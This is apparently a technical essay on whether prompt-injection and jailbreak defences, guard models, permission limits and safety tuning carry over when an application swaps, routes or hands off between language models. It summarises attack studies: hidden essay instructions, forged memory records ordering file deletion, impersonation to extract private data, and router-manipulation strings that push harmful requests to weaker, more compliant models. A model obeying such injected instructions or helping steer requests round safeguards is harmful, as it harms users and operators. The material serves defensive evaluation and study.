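A student can also pick up traits that the teacher's output never mentions. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on the numbers sometimes named cats as their favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but attempts to pass a trait between different base models mostly failed.

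*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the test between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, with cats, dogs and tigers. Qwen students trained on OLMo's numbers named the teacher's animal less often than the original Qwen did. For tigers, for example, the rate was 2.6% instead of 8.4%. When OLMo students trained on Qwen's numbers, the largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs. Even when the teacher and student share a base model, the trait may not transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral.

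More recent work suggests that traits can pass between models with different bases. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary prose can carry a trait between different architectures, which may mean the earlier attempts failed because they used numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the teacher and student needn't share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The models it studied hadn't yet had chat training, and transfer between two of them could be stronger in one direction than the other.

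Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found the effect without LoRA.

A favourite animal is very different from a habit of refusing harmful requests, so these experiments give a developer little reason to expect safety tuning to pass through unrelated data. Including the old model's refusals in the training data is a more dependable method. The experiments also suggest that removing a teacher's visible mistakes from its answers may not remove every unwanted tendency, because some students picked up the trait even after the researchers had filtered the training data.

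### What a closed vendor's customer can keep

A developer who can reach a model only through a vendor's interface can't use most of these methods. Patches require access to the weights, and directions and maps require access to the internal representations. The vendor could apply these methods to its own models, but the developer can only add prompts and filters around the model or, if the vendor offers it, fine-tune on their own examples.

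OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. As with GPT-5, tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the base models, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which they have to arrange through OpenAI's sales team.

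Suppose the shop's tuned model for refund claims is a version of GPT-4.1. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but Luna won't have been trained on the shop's examples. After 6 January the shop can't use the self-serve platform to train a newer model on them. If the shop saved the emails and the correct decisions, it could use them to tune an open model or to check how Luna handles the same claims.

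A customer may have to retrain even when the base model stays the same. Microsoft also hosts GPT-4o and plans to keep tuned versions of the model's August 2024 release running until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to move to its service, but they had to start by 31 March 2026, bring their training data and tune the model again.

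## Do the prompts, filters and permissions built around one model protect the next?

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still put defences around it. Suppose the shop has three. Its system prompt warns the model not to follow instructions in emails, the shop itself runs a guard model that screens each email, and the refund tool won't pay more than £100.

All of these stay in place after a swap, but they depend on the model to different degrees. The warning works only as far as the new model follows it. The guard model classifies the same email the same way, but the new model may be vulnerable to different emails. The £100 limit depends least on the model.

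### A detection prompt can fail on a sibling model

Some defence prompts ask a model to detect attacks. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) developed one for a university course where a language model grades essays and some students hide instructions in their essays to raise their marks. An automated process using GPT-4.1-mini alternately improved the attacks and the detection prompt. After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues tested the prompt on 143 real essays with hidden instructions and 100 without, then gave it unchanged to three other models.

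| Model | Injections detected with the starting prompt | Injections detected with the tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The prompt worked better on another vendor's model than on the one it came from, but it nearly stopped working on GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model from the same vendor and generation. The 98% is partly due to Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which caught most injections even with the starting prompt.

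GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed most injections. With the tuned prompt, they flagged no honest essays, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 11% of them. A teacher who moved to GPT-4.1-nano would therefore see fewer false alarms and might think the swap had improved the system.

Retuning the prompt on the new model sometimes helps. Detection reached 89% after four rounds on Flash-Lite, but only 34% on GPT-4.1-nano. An application that has to run on GPT-4.1-nano probably needs a different kind of defence.

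### The same warning on five models

Other defence prompts tell the working model to ignore injected instructions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested one on a task with a known answer. A solver, a program that answers questions in formal logic, decides whether a formula can be true, and a second program checks the result. The model only has to report the result to the user, but the attacker adds a comment or note that contradicts it. The hardened prompt labels the formula and notes as untrusted and tells the model that the solver's result takes priority.

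Huang and Deng made 96 attempts on each model with each prompt and counted an attempt as a success if the model gave the user the wrong conclusion.

| Model | Attack success with the ordinary prompt | Attack success with the hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |
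| All five | 61% | 14% |

The prompt helped every model, but by very different amounts. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were about equally vulnerable without it, yet with it, attacks worked four times as often on Llama as on DeepSeek-R1. A developer who knew only how often attacks worked without the prompt couldn't have predicted this difference.

The prompt was also less effective against attackers who knew about it. Huang and Deng wrote two attacks to counter it, which succeeded 43% and 22% of the time across the five models. These were small open models on a narrow task, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier models. But attackers probably have this advantage more widely, because defence prompts are often easy to guess.

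A small change to a prompt can also matter much more on one model than on another. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) placed a forged record in an agent's memory that ordered it to delete files. Without further instruction, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini each issued the delete command in all 150 trials. Leong then added one of two instructions to examine the record before acting. Either one cut GPT-5.4's deletions to zero. On GPT-4.1-mini, the shorter instruction cut them to 6, but the longer one, which ended by telling the model to go ahead with the user's request, left them at 150. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deletions fell from 150 to 10 with the shorter instruction and to 58 with the longer one.

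Leong concludes that the study's prompt defences were model-specific and that attackers could get around them. The 150 trials repeat ten versions of the record, so they provide less evidence than 150 independent tests would. Leong corrected the paper's original headline findings in October 2026 and has released no data. I'd rely on the contrast between models more than on the exact counts.

### Attacks carried over better than defences

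Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, compared how well attacks and defences transfer in a simulation where one agent holds private information about a person and another tries to extract it through emails and messages. In each of two rounds, an automated search improved the attacker's instructions and then the defender's. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

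The first attack was a false claim that the person had consented and that the matter was urgent. The search then produced a rule requiring the defender to get explicit consent from the person. The second attack got around this rule by impersonating the person, and the second defence was a step-by-step procedure for checking who had sent each message.

Zhang and Yang then changed only the defender's model. They measured *leak velocity*, which is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if the leaks come later, and zero if nothing leaks. It rises and falls for similar reasons to an attack success rate, but the two are different measures.

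| Defender's model | First attack, basic instructions | First attack, consent rule | Second attack, consent rule | Second attack, identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
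| gpt-oss-20B | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Both attacks caused leaks on every other model, though fewer than on GPT-4.1-mini. The consent rule also carried over well, except to GPT-4.1-nano. The identity checks helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but made little or no difference to the other three.

Zhang and Yang suggest that long, detailed instructions protect only models that are good at following them. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano favour this explanation over the possibility that the second attack was already weak on some models, leaving the identity checks little to prevent. Both models started at 17.1%, and only Gemini improved. The results come from five scenarios, so differences of a few points could be noise.

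The same problem can arise before an application is released, if developers write their prompts on a cheap model and then deploy a better one. When Zhang and Yang developed the second defence with GPT-4.1-nano as the defender, it allowed a leak velocity of 23.3% against the second attack, compared with 7.1% when they used GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the search on GPT-4.1-mini gave 6.6%, so chance differences between searches probably don't explain the gap.

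### An unchanged guard model can let more attacks through

The shop may lose a guard model run by a vendor when it changes vendors, but it will keep one it runs itself. If that guard reads only incoming emails, its verdict on each email won't change when the main model does.

The guard's protection can still change. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 200 malicious emails worked on the old model and 40 on the new one, but only ten worked on both. Suppose the shop tuned its guard on known attacks, so it catches 36 of the 40 that work on the old model. Of the 40 that work on the new model, it catches nine of the ten that also worked on the old one and 15 of the other 30. The number of successful attacks that get past the guard rises from 4 to 16, although neither the guard nor the new model looks worse when tested separately.

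Guards that read the main model's reply as well as the prompt have more evidence, since a reply can reveal that a harmless-looking prompt was an attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* reports that Llama Guard 2 caught only 71.6% of one set of jailbreaks when it read the prompts alone.

A guard that reads replies depends more on the model that writes them. Suppose the guard gives each reply a risk score, and the shop blocks replies that score above 0.8 because the old model's harmless replies rarely scored that high. If the new model writes in a different style, its harmless replies may score higher, and the guard may block too many of them. The guard will also miss more harmful replies if those score lower. These effects are predicted rather than measured, but the shop can check for them by scoring a sample of the new model's replies.

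The draft-model proposal avoids this dependence. Very small models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, write several draft answers to each prompt, and an ordinary guard then reads the prompt and the drafts together. A jailbreak that works on a large model often gets an unsafe answer from a small one too, so the guard can use the drafts to detect the attack.

The drafts reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with a guard that read only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with one that waited for the main model's reply. All three approaches handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The gains varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33 and 45 points, so the drafts probably did worse than the ordinary guard in some settings.

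After a swap, the small models keep writing the same kind of drafts, so the shop doesn't have to adjust the guard to a new style of reply. But the drafts can reveal an attack only if it also works on the small models. Attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones, although a model with 135 million parameters might not process a complicated attack well enough for it to work. The tests also used jailbreaks against models from 2024, so we don't know how well drafts would reveal hidden instructions in an email.

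### What a £100 limit still guarantees

After any swap, the £100 limit still caps each refund, as long as the agent has no other way to move money.

A refund can be under the limit even if the shop doesn't owe it. Suppose attackers send 200 emails that each ask for £95. If 5% succeed on the old model and 20% on the new one, the shop's loss rises from £950 to £3,800, with every payment below the limit. Even without an attack, the new model might settle an honest £180 claim with two refunds of £90, which would avoid the rule about passing large claims to staff.

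More checks in the tool's code would reduce the possible loss. The tool could refund no more than the customer paid for the order, send the money only to the original card and allow one refund per order. An attacker could then get back only what they had paid. The checks must take the price and card from the shop's records, because any value the model supplies could have come from the attacker's email.

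Leong tested this kind of protection for the file-deleting agent, using a monitor that runs outside the model. The monitor accepts only records with a valid signature and allows deletions only within the folders that a permission token covers. Across 1,350 trials in a test environment, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before the model saw them, and none of the 83 attempts to delete a file outside a token's scope succeeded.

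The monitor couldn't tell whether a permitted deletion was a good idea. In 31 of 42 further trials, an intermediary with a valid token got the agent to delete files the token covered. These deletions are like the £95 refunds, which the rules allow but the shop doesn't want. The monitor follows fixed rules, so the trials mainly confirm that its code works as intended. They don't measure how well it would resist an attacker looking for bugs in that code.

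Approval by a person falls between a prompt and a hard limit in how much it depends on the model. The new model may ignore a system prompt that tells it to pass large claims to staff, but it can't skip approval if the refund tool's code requires it. Staff who decide from the model's summary of a claim still depend on the model, and instructions injected into an email can influence that summary, so they should see the original email and the order record instead. The new model might also send them so many claims that they stop reading carefully.

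Limits on payments don't protect the customer from a false reply either. In about half of the attacks that beat Huang and Deng's hardened prompt, the model correctly repeated the solver's result and then gave the user the opposite conclusion. A check that reads only the repeated result would miss these. Huang and Deng prove that code can eliminate wrong conclusions by taking the answer from the verified result without using the model. Similarly, the shop's harness could copy the refund amount from the payment record into each email. It could do the same for the reason a claim failed only if the shop's records contained that reason.

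### INFUSE tested several defences on the same agents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defence prompts, guard models and permissions on agents that work through a computer's command line. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks hidden in material the agent may read, including files and program output. The attacks try to make the agent do things like leak passwords or install malicious software. The agent runs in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness whose only tool executes one command per turn.

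Each attempt is one run of a task with one hidden attack, and it succeeds if a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges that the attack influenced what the agent did or decided. Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. The average was 15.4% when a program checked for concrete evidence instead, such as altered files. In a sample that people also rated, the judge missed 40% of the successful attacks. Many cases in that sample were chosen because judges had disagreed, so the judge's usual error rate should be lower, but the true success rate may still be above 19.6%.

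Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without defences, attacks on these tasks succeeded 58.2% of the time, so the results below don't apply to the full benchmark.

| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Marks the user's task as the only instruction to follow and repeats this after every step | 14.3% |
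| Delimiters | Labels each piece of outside material with its source and as untrusted | about 26% |
| Paraphrasing | Has the model rewrite outside material as neutral facts before using it | about 42% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks outside material that a guard model calls malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with another guard model | 44.0% |

Hardening did much better than the guard models, even though it depends more on the main model. Both guards were general classifiers for unsafe conversations, and many hidden instructions looked like ordinary technical work, such as changing a package's version number. A guard trained to recognise prompt injection might do better. Unlike Huang and Deng's two adaptive attacks, these attacks weren't written to counter the hardened prompt, so 14.3% probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows about it. For four of the five models, Nguyen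 and colleagues ran the three prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the comparison with guards isn't exact.

The effects again varied by model. Hardening cut attack success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 68.6 points and raised the share of user tasks it completed by 42.4 points, but lowered that share by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B. Paraphrasing slightly increased attack success on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. In a much smaller jailbreak test in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), paraphrasing cut successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 9 in 20 to 1 in 20, but on Mistral-7B they rose from 10 to 12.

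Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two permission systems, Progent and CaMeL, which derive the agent's permissions from the user's request and block all other actions. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any of five models. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four models with task scores completed at least 64% fewer tasks.

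This is a poor result for a type of defence that should depend little on the model. One likely reason is that shell commands are hard to police. Code can compare the amount in a refund request with £100, but a shell command can do almost anything and can be written in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations for this reason. The judge also assessed what the agent decided to do, so it may have counted attacks that the permission system then blocked. The result is weak evidence about how much harm such systems prevent, but it shows that carrying a permission system over to a new kind of tool can make it much less useful.

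Training a model to resist prompt injection worked better. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion. Like other safety tuning, this protection is lost when the application switches to another model.

### Most attacks failed when the harness changed

A developer can also change the harness and keep the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both give the model separate tools instead of a single command line. Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again.

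| Model | New harness | Attacks repeated | Worked again | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Code | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Code | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Codex CLI | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Codex CLI | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

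The 22.4% is a transfer rate between harnesses, so it doesn't show how many other attacks would work only in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Some of the attacks would probably have failed even if repeated in Mini-SWE-Agent, as many of the Arena's attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

Some agents may have avoided the attack because they struggled with the task. GPT-4o-mini completed few user tasks in either new harness, and an agent that gets stuck early may never read the hidden instruction or carry it out. Better tools could make such an agent both more useful and easier to attack. Trouble with the tasks can't explain every result, since GPT-5.4 completed over half of its tasks and still resisted 84% of the repeated attacks.

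### Robustness depends on more than the model

An attack success rate depends on the harness, tasks, defences and limits used in the test, as well as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. A developer who switched to Sonnet because of that figure and gave it a larger budget could see a higher rate.

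Models also differ a lot in the same harness. In Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5's rate was 26.3% and GPT-5-Nano's was 8.4%, although GPT-5 is much more capable. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

Comparing models without the application's defences can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. In Huang and Deng's test, attacks succeeded more often on gpt-oss-20B than on Llama-3.1-8B, by 37 percentage points with the ordinary prompt but only two with the hardened one. A developer who planned to use the hardened prompt would have had little reason to reject gpt-oss-20B on security grounds.

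## What can go wrong when a router or fallback changes the model?

A developer can test a new model before a planned upgrade, but a router or fallback changes the model for a single request, often while a customer is waiting. An attack may therefore reach any model in the application. If the shop adds a cheaper model for simple emails and keeps its usual, stronger model for difficult ones, its security depends partly on which model receives each malicious email.

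### How a router picks a model

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a small classifier scores how difficult each request looks and the router compares the score with a threshold. "Where is my parcel?" might score 0.1, and a dispute over a half-refunded order with two discount codes might score 0.7. With a threshold of 0.4, the first email goes to the cheap model and the second to the strong one. If the shop can afford to send only a fifth of its emails to the strong model, it raises the threshold until only a fifth of a sample of typical emails score above it. Some systems instead send each request to the cheap model first and try a stronger one only if the answer looks poor.

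RouteLLM is a set of open-source routers that several studies have tested. The routers were trained largely on 80,000 comparisons between two models' answers, and they score each request by how likely the strong model is to give the better answer. The score doesn't measure whether the request is harmful or whether the cheap model would resist an attack.

### Cost routers sent most harmful requests to the weaker model

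For an application with several models,

system attack success rate = sum over models of (share of attacks that reach the model) × (success rate of those attacks on it)

The shares are fractions of the attacks, not of all requests. A router that splits the shop's ordinary emails evenly between the two models could still send nearly every malicious email to the weaker one.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found that some routers do this. They gave 50 harmful requests to three RouteLLM routers, which chose between Mistral-7B and GPT-4o. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock.

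| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% |

Mistral-7B complied with all the harmful requests, even without a jailbreak, and GPT-4o complied with none. With the matrix-factorisation router, the system's rate is therefore

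0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 0% = 96%

Choosing at random between two models would give 50%. Using the router to save money would remove nearly all the protection that GPT-4o's safety tuning provides.

The routers seem to have routed requests more by topic than by difficulty. The matrix-factorisation router sent every simple arithmetic problem to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could have answered just as well. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding keywords to prompts on other subjects, the routing decision changed 98% of the time on average.

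The sample is small and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current routers. Routing can still matter for newer models. Gray Swan's rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for Luna. A router that sent 90% of those attacks to Luna and the rest to Sol would have a rate of about 41.5%, provided the attacks it sent to each model were typical.

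### Attackers can influence the choice

Attackers can also manipulate the router. Some want to use the strong model at the cheap model's price or run up the application's bill. Others want to send a harmful request to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

The attacks add text that moves the router's score across the threshold. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, strings found by an automated search worked well, but simply telling the system to treat a request as complex didn't. The strings also worked on routers that weren't used in the search, including commercial ones. Anyone who emails the shop controls part of what its router reads, so an outsider could attempt this kind of attack.

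*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these attacks help with jailbreaks, using 50 harmful requests, each in a plain version and four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time, and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B did so 76.0% of the time. The table shows four RouteLLM routers before and after an attack by someone who can see the router's scores. The last column applies the formula above to the two models' average rates.

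| Router | Prompts sent to the weaker model | Harmful answers, measured | Harmful answers, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50.0% → 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% | 43.2% → 73.5% |
| Similarity ranking | 50.4% → 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% | 43.5% → 58.0% |
| BERT classifier | 50.0% → 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% | 43.2% → 50.7% |
| Language-model classifier | 50.0% → 47.8% | 40.4% → 39.5% | 43.2% → 41.8% |

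The calculated rates are within three points of the measured ones, so a developer who knows each model's rate and which models the attacks reach can estimate the system's rate fairly well. The attack slightly backfired on the last router, perhaps because strings of odd characters make a request look harder. An attack written in ordinary language raised that router's rate to 50.8% without needing access to the router.

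Zhang, Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that about half of these harmful prompts went to each model before the attack. Kassem and colleagues used the default threshold, and the same matrix-factorisation router sent 96% of plain harmful requests to the weaker model without any attack. In that setting, an attacker would have little reason to manipulate the router.

Rerouting a jailbreak helps an attacker only if the second model is easier to jailbreak. If Mixtral had also given harmful answers 10.4% of the time, moving prompts to it wouldn't have raised the system's rate. The shop can therefore limit the damage by choosing a cheap model that meets the same security standard as its main one.

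### A filter for routing attacks

RerouteGuard is a small classifier that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each request with four ordinary ones and decides by majority vote whether the request belongs with them. In the RerouteGuard paper's tests, it caught more than 99% of manipulated requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary ones on average. Each check took 0.009 seconds.

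General-purpose guards did much worse. Prompt Guard flagged nearly all ordinary requests too, and Llama Guard did about as well as guessing. A vote among four routers had almost no effect, because text that misled one router usually misled the others.

RerouteGuard's near-perfect score comes from tests on attacks made by the same three methods as its training examples. Attackers who could see inside both the router and RerouteGuard, and designed their text to fool both, still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The tests also used attacks that push simple requests to the expensive model, so they provide little evidence of how well the filter stops harmful requests from reaching the weaker one. RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely difficult requests. At that rate, it would block about 40 of every 1,000 complicated but honest emails the shop received.

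### A router that considers security

Another approach is to have the router choose models partly for their security. Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared 12 open models in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) and found that the best model for ordinary questions often isn't the best at resisting attacks. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco specialised for security work, ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness. The larger Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness.

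Their router, SCRouter, first estimates the probability w that a request is security-sensitive, such as a harmful request or a prompt injection. It then predicts how useful and how safe each model's answer would be and combines the two:

quality = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × safety

Suppose model A scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.50 for safety, and model B scores 0.60 and 0.95. For a parcel enquiry with a safety weight of w = 0.1, A's quality is 0.86 and B's is 0.64, so the request goes to A if the costs are equal. For a suspicious email with w = 0.9, A's quality is 0.54 and B's is 0.92, so it goes to B. SCRouter also weighs cost and sets a maximum answer length, because a short refusal is often the safest answer to a harmful request.

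Zhang, Huang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where choosing a model at random is 0% and choosing the best model for every request is 100%. SCRouter scored 60.9%, compared with 48.0% for the best existing router. Most of the gain came from security-sensitive requests, where the scores were 72.0% and 39.1%.

SCRouter identified 99.6% of security-sensitive requests from the sources it had trained on but only 74.2% of those from new sources. The remaining quarter or so would get a low w and go to whichever model looked most useful. If the suspicious email got w = 0.1, for example, it would go to A. SCRouter's score on security-sensitive requests from new sources fell to 47.3%, though the best existing router's fell to 0.3%.

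The "security" score also covers matters such as stereotypes and fairness, so it isn't an attack success rate. The benchmark contains only single text requests to open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and none of its attacks is designed to fool SCRouter itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say that SCRouter is not a safety guarantee.

### The new model inherits a transcript it didn't write

A router or fallback can also change the model partway through a conversation or task (a *handoff*). The new model usually receives the transcript so far, including answers another model wrote. Suppose the cheap model has wrongly told a customer that her kettle is within the thirty-day limit. The strong model then takes over a conversation in which the shop appears to have accepted her claim.

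Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of a single handoff. Model A wrote every reply except the last, and model B wrote the last one. They compared this with B writing the whole conversation:

effect of the handoff = score with A then B − score with B throughout

One study tested handoffs between all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, using 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In the first benchmark, each user message adds instructions, such as length or format requirements, and the last reply must satisfy all of them. Handoffs changed the success rate on this benchmark by −8 to +13 percentage points, depending on the pair. Eighteen of the 72 effects were statistically significant at the 95% level, when chance alone would produce about four.

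The effect of a switch depended on which model took over from which. GPT-5 nano did 13.1 points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano. Some of the gains may occur because the next model can use a strong model's earlier replies as examples of how to meet the instructions.

In the second benchmark, models answered questions about a passage. Most effects were smaller, up to about four points either way. The passage stayed in the transcript, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes kept to the previous model's answers instead of checking the passage. In the shop, the strong model might repeat the mistake about the thirty days even with the order date in its context.

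In longer tasks, the new model inherits more of the earlier model's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran 58,000 attempts at fixing software faults. Some runs switched from a cheap model to a strong one, some switched from strong to cheap, and others used a single model for comparison. The table shows how much of the strong model's advantage over the cheap one each handoff retained. At 0%, the result is no better than using the cheap model throughout, and at 100% it matches using the strong model throughout.

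| Handoff | With the full transcript | Without the transcript, keeping the edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

The strong models did better when they didn't see the cheap model's transcript, but seeing the strong model's transcript helped the cheap models. Switching to a strong model late could also be expensive. Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full transcript cost an average of $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start, and it solved fewer tasks.

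Both studies measure task performance, not safety. But they suggest a safety risk, because a model that sticks with its predecessor's mistaken answer might also continue a harmful task that its predecessor had accepted. An earlier refusal might instead make the new model more cautious. A direct test could repeat Khraishi and colleagues' comparison but measure attack success rates, running the same attack once with B throughout and once with A writing the replies before B takes over.

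### Why Anthropic sends some requests to a less capable model

Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a safeguard. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An update on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now trigger far fewer fallbacks, while requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design go to Opus 5.

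Sending harmful requests to the weaker model was the flaw in the cost routers, but it can make sense for requests about biological weapons. Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so its help would be less dangerous. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a shop whose model issues refunds, because a refund the shop doesn't owe costs the same whichever model issues it. The shop gains from a less capable model only if that model is also harder to trick.

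The triggers vary by model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists them for two later models:

| Request | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
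| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. If the refund agent ran on Opus 5.5, a stranger's email might change which model handles it. This would help an attacker only if the fallback model were easier to hijack, which the shop would have to test.

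### Automatic in the apps, optional for developers

Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this setting off. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses so that the user can edit the message or choose another model.

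Developers who use the API have to turn the fallback on. Anthropic's help page states this difference without explaining it, but one likely reason is that developers need to control which models their applications use. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can name up to three fallback models if they want only models they have approved. They can also let Anthropic choose, but its recommendations can change, so a request might go to a model the developer has never tested.

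Without a fallback, a blocked request returns a normal response, marked as a refusal, instead of an error. If the shop's harness checks only for errors, it might treat an empty refusal as a finished reply and send the customer a blank email. With a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where the switch happened.

After a fallback, the API stores the choice for about an hour and can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. These later replies may have no marker, although each response still names the model and its usage record shows that a fallback answered. A developer who counts only the markers will underestimate how often the fallback model is used.

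### The June 2026 dispute

On launch day, Willison (2026) noted in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the safeguards triggered often enough for the API to have new mechanisms to handle them. Constellation Research reported a backlash against the downgrades to Opus 4.8 and quoted Anthropic's statement that users would see a notice and a label. Constellation's analysts called this more transparent but doubted it would satisfy everyone.

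A switch was harder for developers to see when the API was streaming its answer piece by piece and the classifier blocked the request before any output appeared. According to Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the stream then started with Opus 4.8's answer and contained no event to mark the change. The guide called this retry "invisible", although the final usage record still showed which model had answered. Anthropic's current documentation says that the stream opens with a marker and names the fallback model at the start.

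### Where the fallback can fail

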